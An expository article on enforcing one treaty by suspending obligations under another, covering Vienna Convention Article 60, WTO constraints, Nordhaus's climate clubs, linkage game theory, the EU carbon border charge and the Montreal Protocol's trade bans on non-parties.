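# Cross-agreement sanctions and treaty linkage: enforcing one treaty by suspending another

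## What it means to enforce one treaty through another

Treaty linkage means making rights or benefits under one agreement depend on conduct under another. In an invented example, two states, Norvia and Estria, belong to a treaty that caps each member's tuna catch. An earlier trade agreement between them limits the duty each can charge on the other's furniture to 5 per cent. Norvia lands twice its tuna quota and ignores complaints. Estria doesn't overfish in reply, because the stock is already shrinking and its own boats depend on it. Instead, it raises the duty on Norvian furniture to 30 per cent and announces that it will lower the duty when Norvia reduces its catch. Neither agreement mentions the goods covered by the other, so Estria appears to have broken the trade agreement in response to Norvia's breach of the tuna treaty.

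Whether international law permits what Estria did depends mostly on the wording of the trade agreement and on whether some higher body has authorised the duty. The duty's legality doesn't determine whether it would reduce the catch.

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of the economic theory, takes the terms "enforcement linkage" and "participation linkage" from the economist Giovanni Maggi. In enforcement linkage, a state uses another agreement to punish a member that breaks a treaty, as Estria punished Norvia. In participation linkage, a state uses another agreement to get a state to join a treaty. If Norvia had not signed the tuna treaty, and Estria had taxed its furniture until it signed, that would have been participation linkage. The economic pressure might be identical in both cases, but the legal difference is large because a state that never joined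 has broken no promise.

Real trade agreements contain both kinds. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, found 44 regional trade agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting substances, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out. Some of the clauses require a trading partner to comply with the Protocol, while others make control of the chemicals a duty under the trade agreement itself. Of the 44 agreements, 36 back their clauses with binding dispute settlement. Enforcement through a trade agreement appeals to a sender because trade penalties under the Protocol apply only to ozone-related goods, while retaliation under a trade agreement could fall on almost anything the two countries sell each other.

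Their results suggest, though, that at least part of the clauses' effect came from something other than fear of tariffs. Countries that signed trade agreements without such clauses went on to use more of the chemicals relative to their Protocol targets (while mostly staying within them), and the clauses reduced or reversed that rise for many of the substances. But the effect did not depend on whether anyone could enforce the clause through the trade agreement.

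Newspapers would call Estria's duty a sanction. In ordinary use, a sanction is any burden that one state or group of states (the sender) imposes on another (the target) because of its conduct. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, calls the term imprecise in its commentary on *Countermeasures* and notes that the UN Charter's chapter on threats to peace uses only the word "measures". Lawyers care more about whether the sender is breaking an obligation of its own.

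An unfriendly act that breaches no obligation to the target is retorsion. It may be very painful, but it is lawful without further justification. The commission's examples are limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes of various kinds and the end of voluntary aid. If Estria cancelled a fisheries grant to Norvia that it had never promised to keep paying, Norvia would have no legal complaint. Suspending concessions, by contrast, needs a legal basis because it withdraws trade rights, such as low tariffs, that the sender would otherwise owe the target. The same embargo can therefore be retorsion against a state that has no trade agreement with the sender and a breach against a state that has one.

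### Article 60 and the broken treaty

The oldest answer to a partner who cheats is to stop performing one's own side of the same bargain. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, regulates that answer in Article 60. A material breach has to come first, which means either a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the innocent one may then terminate it or suspend all or part of it. If it has many, Article 60 distributes the right to respond:

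- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, but only if the treaty is of such a character that one material breach radically changes every party's position as to further performance.

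The response is also slow. Article 65 requires a party to notify the others of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Article 60 does not override the treaty's own rules on breach, and it does not apply to provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a state cannot mistreat prisoners on the ground that its enemy did so first.

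All of these powers concern "the treaty", meaning the one the violator broke. Estria may use Article 60 to suspend its tuna obligations, but the article gives it no right over the furniture duty, however serious the overfishing. Treaty drafters have found a way around this limit. If the trade agreement names respect for the tuna quota as an essential commitment, overfishing is a material breach of that agreement too, and Article 60 applies to both treaties. Without such wording, each treaty's remedies apply only to that treaty by default.

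### Why suspension fails when a treaty protects everyone

For many treaties the default rule is adequate. If Norvia bars Estria's airline from landing, Estria can bar Norvia's without involving any third country. Pauwelyn (2003), in *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations*, traces the distinction between types of obligation to Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the International Law Commission on the law of treaties in the 1950s. Fitzmaurice separated reciprocal obligations, which each state performs towards particular other states, from two kinds that cannot be divided this way. Interdependent obligations, such as disarmament, make sense only if everyone performs them. Integral obligations, such as the ban on genocide, bind each state regardless of what the others do. Pauwelyn calls both kinds "collective" and counts certain duties on global warming and biodiversity as integral.

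Emissions cuts show the problem most clearly, since nobody can withhold a stable climate from one country. In a hypothetical example, ten states each agree to cut one unit of emissions. Each cut costs the state that makes it 4 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1, for a total benefit of 10. A state that defects saves 4 and loses 1 in climate benefit, so it comes out 3 ahead.

If a single neighbour suspends its own cut in reply, the defector loses 1 but is still 2 better off than under full compliance, and eight states that did nothing wrong also lose 1 each. If all nine suspend, the defector ends up 6 worse off than under full compliance, but so does every other state, and there is no working treaty left to enforce. The lone suspender also has a credibility problem, because with these numbers it saves money by suspending, so its retaliation is hard to distinguish from defection.

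A training limit is a treaty cap on the computation used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has the same structure if the danger from an over-limit model reaches every country, because a state that responds to one such model by training another adds to a risk it also bears. But a training limit also closely resembles disarmament, since a state might fear falling behind the violator more than it fears its own model. Article 60 could well release that state to resume training, on the ground that the breach had radically changed its position. This would free the injured state from the treaty without bringing the violator back into compliance, and the limit would collapse if several states did the same.

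Collective obligations also raise a legal difficulty. A state that suspends an emissions duty in response to a violation withdraws performance from every other party, including those that have complied. Pauwelyn argues that suspending any integral obligation is therefore unlawful. His reading goes further than the text of Article 60, whose express ban covers only humanitarian provisions, and he says the ban should have been wider.

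The International Law Commission met the same problem when it wrote its rules on countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they did not answer another state's earlier breach. It decided that a state taking countermeasures need not suspend the same obligation that the other side broke, or a closely related one. The injured state may have no equivalent obligation to suspend, or may already have performed its side. Some replies in kind are also unthinkable. The commission's July 2001 draft, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, added the more practical reason that answering human rights violations with human rights violations would be most unlikely to make the violator comply. However, a response on the same or a related subject is more likely to count as necessary and proportionate.

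### Why trade, and what WTO members owe each other

If the broken treaty offers no usable penalty, a sender has to find something it can take from the target without taking it from everyone, and trade rights meet that requirement. Economists distinguish public goods, such as a stable climate, from club goods, whose benefits a group can deny to outsiders. Conconi describes the suggestion that states link the two so that the club good helps secure the public good. Pauwelyn makes a compatible legal argument that trade obligations in the World Trade Organization are essentially bundles of two-way promises, closer to contracts than to criminal law, so one member can suspend them towards another without affecting the rest. He concedes that not everyone will share this classification, and he insists on testing it obligation by obligation. It does match how tariffs work, since Estria can put a duty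 on Norvian furniture alone. Estria's furniture buyers will pay part of that duty, which affects the calculation of penalty tariffs, but Norvia is still the target.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers agreements that govern trade among more than 160 members. The core agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 nations signed in 1947. A chapter in the *Handbook of Commercial Policy* (2016) on the economics of such agreements gives a section each to reciprocity, non-discrimination and tariff bindings. Reciprocity means that members bargain by exchanging one market opening for another. The other two are promises that a penalty tariff is likely to break. The non-discrimination rule, called most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a member that grants a low tariff to one country's goods to grant it to like goods from every other member, with exceptions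 for regional trade agreements and preferences for developing countries. A tariff binding is a promise not to exceed a set ceiling on a given product. Suppose Estria has bound its furniture duty at 10 per cent and charges 5. It may raise the duty to 9 per cent for all members without breaking either promise. Charging 9 per cent to Norvia alone would break most-favoured-nation treatment, and charging Norvia alone 30 per cent would also break the binding.

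Punitive tariffs are the most obvious economic sanction short of ending aid, and because WTO membership is so broad, they now need a legal justification almost everywhere. A punitive tariff between two WTO members is normally a breach of their obligations, while one between states with no trade agreement is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

### Five legal routes

A sender can look for that justification in five places.

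1. A shared package of agreements. States adopt several agreements as one deal with a common enforcement system, and a member can then answer a breach of one agreement by suspending obligations under another. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, governments had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, which put intellectual property in the same package as trade in goods. Cross-retaliation inside the WTO is the case to study here.

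2. A suspension clause in the second agreement. The trade agreement names an outside commitment, such as respect for human rights, and allows a party to suspend trade benefits if the other party breaks it. The European Union's agreements with essential-element clauses illustrate this route. A looser relative is the EU's scheme of tariff preferences for developing countries, which the EU grants unilaterally and can withdraw from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour.

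3. An exception in the second agreement. The trade agreement lists purposes for which a member may depart from its rules, and the sender argues that its measure serves one of them. GATT has exceptions for health, for exhaustible natural resources and for essential security interests, among others. The disputes over national security exceptions show how far this stretches, beginning with Russia's restrictions on transit traffic from Ukraine, on which a WTO panel reported in 2019.

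4. A countermeasure. Here the second agreement offers no help, and the sender relies on general international law. Unlike suspension under Article 60, a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses the sender from performing it for the time being, subject to conditions that Mexico's soft-drink tax and the blockade of Qatar both bring out.

5. A Security Council decision. The UN Security Council can order member states to cut trade with a country that threatens international peace, and GATT contains an exception for action that members take under their Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes are the main examples.

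Fewer options are available against a state that never joined the first treaty. Countermeasures are unavailable because they must respond to a breach, and the non-member has committed none. A package or a suspension clause helps only if the non-member has accepted it. The remaining options are treaty exceptions and the Security Council, which will rarely act merely because a state declined to sign a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members and the tariffs in climate club proposals both target such states. In a dispute with a non-member that belongs to the WTO, defenders of these measures would therefore most naturally rely on the exceptions in GATT.

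## Climate clubs and the arithmetic of penalty tariffs

The defector in the earlier ten-state example was free-riding, since it benefited from the others' emissions cuts without making its own. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how far free-riding lowers carbon prices. He compared them with the social cost of carbon, the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that considers only its own country will price carbon at that country's share of the damage. If the worldwide damage is $25 a tonne and the country makes up a tenth of the world economy, it will choose a price of about $2.50.

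Nordhaus then averaged these self-interested prices across countries, weighting them by size. If damages and emissions are proportional to output, this average equals the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the countries' squared shares of world output. The average would be 10 per cent of the efficient price if the world had ten equal economies, and it is about 12 per cent with the actual distribution of national output.

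A treaty without penalties improves on this only slightly. Suppose that each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Acting alone, a country cuts 1 unit. Members of a pact also count one another's benefits, so in a pact of two each cuts 2 units and gains 4 from the pact's cuts at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 2. A member that left would net only 1.5, so the pact holds. In a pact of four, each member nets 8 but could net 9.5 by leaving, because the other three would still cut 3 units each. In a pact of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving. Nordhaus found the same pattern for identical countries in general, with stable pacts having two or three members regardless of the number of countries or the severity of the damage. Ten such countries would pair off, and their carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

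Nordhaus cites a 2003 review of environmental treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, who found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few included penalties from outside the treaty's subject. In his 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords*, Nordhaus describes both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris accord as voluntary arrangements that induce free-riding.

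### A tariff on staying out

Nordhaus's remedy was to make staying out expensive. Members of his club would each keep a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, using a tax, tradable permits or a mix. They would also charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. The tariff covers all imports because it is meant to bring countries in, and because an outsider does damage through all its emissions, not only those from making exports. At 2 per cent, the calculated penalty was roughly the size of the harm. Being the only outsider would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, against $16 billion of damage that its extra emissions would do to other countries.

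This is participation linkage, but joining is hard to separate from complying, because a member whose carbon price fell below the minimum would count as an outsider.

To see which countries would join, Nordhaus built a model of 15 regions using economic data for 2011. Each region compares its abatement costs, climate damages and trade gains or losses inside and outside the club. A coalition is stable only if no region, and no group of regions acting together, could do better by changing sides. In one example, the carbon price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, joining leaves the US $1.2 billion a year worse off than if nobody cut emissions, while staying out leaves it $7 billion better off. With a 4 per cent tariff, the US loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion by taxing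 imports from the remaining outsiders if it joins. Joining then leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

He ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. In every run the target price equalled the assumed worldwide damage per tonne.

| Target carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Effect of the penalty tariff |
|---|---|---|
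| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a zero tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that took on binding Kyoto targets, again without penalties, and the coalition collapsed in every simulation. These results follow partly from the set-up, because the club always required the full efficient price. That rules out the modest pacts of two or three members that the simpler theory allows, though those pacts would achieve little.

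The last row of the table shows that penalty tariffs work less well when climate damage is very high. At $100 of damage a tonne, a country with a tenth of the world economy has to raise its carbon price from $10 to $100 to join the club, compared with $2.50 to $25 when damage is $25 a tonne. Its abatement cost is roughly sixteen times as high, because it makes a cut four times as large at four times the price. The tariff hurts no more than before, so most regions accept it instead of joining. The penalty then shrinks, because an outsider loses little when few of its customers are in the club.

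The burden also falls unevenly. Canada joined the club in 88 per cent of the regimes with a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa's economy is carbon-intensive, so it must pay for expensive emissions cuts or lose trade. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes passed a threshold.

### Retaliation and the sender's profit

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. In the American example, if the other outsiders retaliated and wiped out the $36.7 billion that the US would earn from taxing their goods, the US would still be $7.4 billion better off joining, since it would lose $1.2 billion inside the club and $8.6 billion outside. But if the US could also stay out and recover its $15.6 billion by taxing the club's goods in return, the tariffs would cancel and it would stay out, as it did when there was no penalty. A real trade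 war would probably leave both sides poorer, and the result would depend on which could bear the losses longer.

Nordhaus proposed "climate amendments" to trade agreements that would permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. He thought it unwise to rely on existing exceptions such as those in GATT Article XX. But under the WTO's founding agreement, an amendment to the most-favoured-nation rule or to the article on tariff bindings takes effect only when every member accepts it, and other amendments that alter members' rights generally bind only those that accept them. The tariff's likely targets would therefore have to agree to it beforehand. They might agree if they expected to join the club anyway, but the scheme would then depend on voluntary participation, which is the problem the tariff was meant to solve.

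The model also assumes that the sender profits. A modest tariff can lower the price that foreign exporters receive, so the importing country may gain at their expense. But sanctions usually cost the sender as well as the target, as the standard collection of cases by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott shows and Nordhaus himself notes.

That profit matters most at the beginning, when the club has hardly any members. In the model, the US would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2 per cent tariff, because it would be taxing everyone else's goods. Without that profit, a country's best choice depends on what the others do. It has little reason to join a club of three small markets, but a strong reason to join one that contains most of its customers. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, concluded from a simple theoretical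 model that linkage is at best a coordination game of this kind, and that one can't rely on players to reach the good outcome. In their laboratory experiment, linking trade to a public good helped in some conditions and hurt in others, depending on how much the players stood to gain from each.

Other models of coalition formation give equally mixed results. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks*, let governments set tariffs and emission taxes while their firms competed for sales. In their numerical results, stable agreements were larger and cut emissions more than in the usual model of an environmental treaty. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* describes a trade-off, since linkage may attract cooperators on the public good but lose some on the linked economic issue. Currarini and Marchiori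 (2022), in *Issue linkage*, found that linking independent issues does not necessarily raise welfare. Much depends on how completely members can exclude outsiders from the benefits of the second issue.

Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, examined a rule that bars countries from signing one agreement without the other. Such a rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small relative to trade and when outsiders could otherwise free-ride on a partial environmental pact. It can backfire when compliance is expensive and a partial pact offers little to free-ride on, because a single country may then prefer to stay out of both agreements. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, argued that even a ban on using trade sanctions for environmental ends could sometimes help.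 Without those sanctions, the remaining members of an environmental pact may find it harder to hold together after one leaves, and a country has less reason to leave if the pact would then dissolve and give it nothing to free-ride on.

### When linked agreements hold

All these models assume that governments carry out what they sign. Economists usually study enforcement linkage with repeated games. In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) studied two governments that cooperate on both tariffs and the environment. In each period, they choose their policies and then see what the other did. If either government breaches the agreement, cooperation ends permanently.

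Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, v the yearly value of cooperation, and d the discount factor, which is the weight a government puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. (Limão also folds into d the chance that the relationship lasts another year.) A cheater gives up v in every later year. Those losses are worth v·d + v·d² + v·d³ and so on, which adds up to v·d/(1−d). The agreement therefore holds if

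g ≤ v·d/(1−d).

With a discount factor of d = 0.8, a government that loses an agreement loses d/(1−d) = 4 times the agreement's value per period, v. An environmental treaty with v = 10 and a gain from cheating of g = 50 fails on its own, because a cheater gains 50 and loses only 40. A trade agreement with v = 20 and g = 40 holds, because a cheater gains 40 and loses 80. Now suppose that a breach of either agreement ends both. A government that cheats on one may as well cheat on both, and it would then gain 90 and lose 120. It therefore complies with both, because the trade agreement's surplus of 40 more than covers the treaty's shortfall of 10.

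Suppose instead that cheating on trade is worth 75, perhaps because a surprise tariff would be very profitable for a protected industry. The trade agreement still holds by itself, because cheating on it gains 75 and costs 80. It no longer holds when it is linked to the treaty, because cheating on both gains 125 and costs 120. A government that would have kept its trade promises now has a reason to break them along with the treaty.

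Governments can avoid this by asking for less. Limão proved that any policies two separate agreements can sustain remain sustainable after linkage. The danger comes from making trade depend on a treaty whose obligations exceed what the two agreements together can enforce. In the second example, if governments halved the treaty's obligations and its g and v fell to 25 and 5, the linked agreements would just hold, at 100 against 100, although the halved treaty would still fail on its own.

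Countries that link trade and environmental agreements could also loosen the trade agreement. Limão showed that when tariffs are easier to enforce than environmental policy and the two policies don't interact, linkage leads to stricter environmental policy and higher tariffs for a range of discount factors. Starting from free trade, a small tariff barely reduces the two countries' joint welfare. It also reduces what each country could gain by cheating on trade, so some of the threat of retaliation can be used to enforce environmental policy instead. Opponents of linkage are right to worry about the higher tariffs, which hurt buyers of imported goods.

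The simple sums apply to unrelated policies, such as car tariffs and whaling rules. A car tariff and a carbon standard for car makers interact, so cheating on both at once may gain less than the sum of the two separate temptations. If it gained 118 instead of 125 in the second example, the linked agreements would hold without anyone giving anything up. Limão's conditions for this are fairly demanding. The pollution has to cross borders, governments have to care about it enough, and industries that compete with imports can't be too powerful. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* gives a related result for issues that governments treat as substitutes, so that losing one hurts more when they have also lost the other. Linkage then creates extra enforcement power, but it reduces that power when the issues are complements.

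Limão assumes that every breach is detected, which favours the treaty. In the first example, if everyone notices a trade violation but inspectors catch an environmental one only some of the time, a government is tempted to secretly breach the environmental treaty while complying with the trade agreement. Doing so gains it 50 and risks 120, so the inspectors need at least a 42 per cent chance of catching the breach. False alarms also weaken the linked agreements, because complying is worth less to a government that may lose both anyway. Even if the inspectors caught every real breach, the linked agreements would fail if the inspectors also wrongly condemned a compliant government more than about one year in sixteen. Without the link, the inspectors' mistakes would not endanger the trade agreement.

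Permanent punishment is also a strong assumption, particularly since countermeasures are supposed to be temporary. If cooperation resumed after five years, the cheater in the first example would lose about 81 and gain 90. The suspension would have to last seven years to deter cheating.

In a symmetric trade agreement, the punisher also loses 20 a year by suspending cooperation, so it may prefer to forgive. Limão acknowledges that governments might not carry out the threat, though he doubts that this would change his comparison of linked and unlinked agreements. In the first example, the threat doesn't have to be very credible. The treaty is only 10 short of being self-enforcing, so a one-in-eight chance of losing trade worth 80 would be enough to stop a government from cheating only on the treaty. If cheating on the treaty gained 80, the chance would have to be one in two. Linkage is therefore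 most plausible when the treaty is already close to self-enforcing and the trade agreement has much more enforcement power than it needs.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a price on the carbon emitted in producing imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. It superficially resembles a climate club, but it doesn't punish anyone for breaking or refusing a treaty. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They must buy certificates for goods imported since 1 January 2026, although sales are set to begin only in February 2027. The certificate price follows the price of permits in the EU's own carbon market, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad.

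If making a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide and EU permits cost €80 per tonne emitted, the importer would owe €160 per tonne of steel under the full charge. That would fall to €100 if the producer had already paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits its own producers receive, so the early bills are much smaller.

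CBAM charges on steel depend on how dirty the steel is and whether its carbon is already taxed, so a country could leave the Paris Agreement and pay very little, or meet its Paris pledge and still pay in full.

Nordhaus considered such charges, which he called carbon duties, and rejected them as a way to build a club. They can discourage production from moving to countries with weak climate rules, but they apply only to the carbon in traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty would barely affect the emissions of its coal-fired power stations. CBAM's deduction gives a foreign government some reason to price carbon, because it can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU, but this is much weaker pressure than a tariff on everything the country sells.

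Trading partners have objected to CBAM anyway. Brazil, South Africa, India and China tried to put unilateral trade measures on the agenda of the 2024 UN climate conference. The United States pressed its complaints bilaterally, and in a joint statement of August 2025 the European Commission promised to work on additional flexibility in applying CBAM. Russia requested WTO consultations with the EU in May 2025, the first formal step in a dispute. At the WTO, the EU can argue that it charges imports for carbon on the same basis as its own producers. Nordhaus's club would lack that defence because its flat tariff on outsiders has no domestic equivalent.

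## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

Nordhaus's club exists only in models, but the Montreal Protocol has restricted trade with non-members since 1990, and every UN member eventually joined. Governments agreed the Protocol in September 1987 to limit two groups of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, used to put out fires. It included a non-party trade measure, a rule that restricts members' trade with states outside the treaty. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff on all imports, the measure applies only to the harmful chemicals and to goods and technology connected with them.

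### What Article 4 forbids

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), first bans trade in the chemicals themselves with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from these outsiders in 1990 and stop exporting them to outsiders in 1993.

At first the export ban bound only developing-country members, while industrialised members faced an accounting rule. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 exports to outsiders could no longer be subtracted. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to an outsider was therefore counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 80. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join. Later amendments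 banned the exports outright and added new chemicals, each with its own date.

| Chemicals | Typical use | Ban on trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs and halons | Cooling, aerosols, foam, fire extinguishers | Imports from 1990, exports from 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Solvents, chemical feedstock | 1993 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) | Very little | 1995 |
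| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | Substitutes for CFCs | 2004 |
| Methyl bromide | Pesticide | One year after the 1997 amendment took effect |
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Substitutes for HCFCs | 2033 |

A country can be a member for one chemical and an outsider for another. A country that had ratified the original Protocol but not the 1990 London Amendment could trade CFCs with members but could not sell them methyl chloroform.

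The second step covers products that contain the chemicals. Members drew up a list of six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of those products from outsiders. Members never made similar lists for the chemicals added later, because most of those chemicals would have disappeared before the bans could begin, and by then the main producers had joined the protocol.

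The third step would have extended the ban much further, to products made with the chemicals but not containing them. In the 1980s these ranged from flash-frozen food to electronics with circuit boards cleaned in CFC solvents. The Protocol required members to decide whether such a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that customs officers would find no trace of the solvent in a finished circuit board, and that testing other goods for residues would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer. Members dropped the idea that year but could still revive it.

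Article 4 also requires members to discourage the export to outsiders of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies or credit for such exports. Equipment that recycles the chemicals or helps replace them is exempt. Proposals for an AI treaty that would stop members from exporting advanced chips to outsiders follow a similar logic.

A state outside the Protocol can avoid the trade bans without joining. Members may trade with it as usual if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and trade rules, and if it has submitted data to prove this. The bans therefore depend more on a state's conduct than on whether it has joined, which matters for their legal defence.

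The latest extension covers HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases them down and, from 1 January 2033, bans trade in them with states that have not accepted the limits. The ban doesn't cover products, so an outsider could still sell members an air conditioner filled with HFCs.

### Barrett's tipping argument

Barrett, whose review of environmental treaties Nordhaus relied on, thinks the trade bans explain much of the Protocol's success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argued that a climate treaty must get states to join and comply while requiring large emissions cuts. Barrett (1998) had already emphasized joining, arguing that cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free-riders, not of making members keep their word.

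A trade ban can deter free-riders because outsiders lose more trade as membership grows. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains the theory that every new member shrank the refrigerant market left to outsiders, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

An invented example shows why such a treaty is hard to start. A country has ten equally important trading partners, and replacing its CFCs would cost it 12. If it stays out, it loses 2 in trade for every partner that has joined. If it joins, it must stop trading with outsiders, so it loses 2 for every partner that has not. With three partners inside, staying out costs 6 and joining costs 26. With nine inside, staying out costs 18 and joining costs 14. The ban discourages the country from joining while most of its partners are outside, and the country joins only when at least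 nine of them have done so.

The Protocol's drafters avoided the worst of this problem by delaying its entry into force until at least eleven states, which together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it, so no state had to start banning trade with outsiders as part of a very small group.

South Korea is the best case for Barrett's argument. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates also put the cost of switching far above the aid it could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to countries that had joined the Protocol, and it joined in 1992. The ban on products made with CFCs threatened those exports most. Members abandoned that ban in 1993, so Korea may have joined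 largely because of a threat that members could not have carried out.

Korea had other reasons to join, however, and for many developing countries money seems to have mattered at least as much as the threat of trade bans. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before the London meeting of 1990, even though the treaty already included that threat and gave developing members ten extra years to comply. India and China, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, said they would join only if richer countries paid. Membership rose quickly after the London meeting created a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million set aside for India and China.

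The effects of the bans and the fund are hard to separate because the first import ban began in January 1990 and the London meeting agreed to the fund that June. The two also reinforced each other. In the invented example, a payment of 10 towards the cost of replacing CFCs would cut the number of partners needed from nine to six. The OECD similarly credited the fund with bringing in India and China, and the trade bans with making membership worthwhile for almost everyone else.

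Cheap substitutes also helped the protocol. Many firms switched faster and at lower cost than they had predicted, although American industry had argued that no affordable alternatives existed. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards and saved more than $300,000 a year on cleaning. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont expected products other than fluorocarbons to replace about a third of CFC use by 2000, and four years later its estimate was about half. The treaty caused some of this innovation, since firms had little reason to develop substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap.

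The companies' interests may be a better explanation than the trade bans for why the early members joined. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes a divided industry in which several large American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals. These firms stood to gain if the whole world had to switch. Their interest also made the threat against outsiders more credible, because a government that banned CFC imports was protecting its own producers of substitutes.

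The amendments provide a rough test of Barrett's argument. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol and 116 had ratified the London Amendment, under which outsiders stood to lose trade in widely used solvents. Only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, whose only ban on trade with outsiders at that point covered HBFCs, which hardly anyone used. This pattern fits the argument, but the Copenhagen Amendment was also two years newer. Even with the stronger bans, the original treaty did not reach universal ratification until 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, and the London Amendment did not until 2012.

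The trade bans were probably decisive for exporters such as Korea and for countries that joined after most of their suppliers had joined. They explain less about why the rich countries that designed the treaty joined, or why India and China did, whose huge home markets made exclusion easier to bear.

*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a 2024 article by Barrett and co-authors, extends the argument to HFCs. It credits the Kigali Amendment's trade measure with making ratification in every country's interest, and cites the US Senate's bipartisan vote for the amendment. The ban was still years away, so any effect on the vote must have come from anticipation of it. American chemical firms again had substitutes to sell, which would explain the vote equally well.

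### How members in breach were treated

Members that break the Protocol face much milder treatment than outsiders. A committee of ten members examines each case, but it can only discuss the problem, publicise it and recommend a response to the full membership. The possible responses are help with money or technology, a formal caution, and suspension of the member's rights under the treaty. Suspension could expose a member to the same trade bans as an outsider. As of 2022, no member had been suspended.

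*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes the first serious cases of non-compliance. Industrialised members had to end almost all use of CFCs by 1 January 1996. In 1995 Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, asked for five more years. The committee treated the request as an admission that the five countries would soon be in breach. It told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to write plans for returning to compliance and judged their first plans inadequate.

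The committee could insist because the Global Environment Facility, an international fund ready to pay for projects in these countries, wanted it to approve each plan first. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline consumption figures and supplied them in full only when the committee would not approve its plan without them. The same approach had worked on Mauritania, which responded almost at once to a threat to cut off its payments from the Protocol's own fund.

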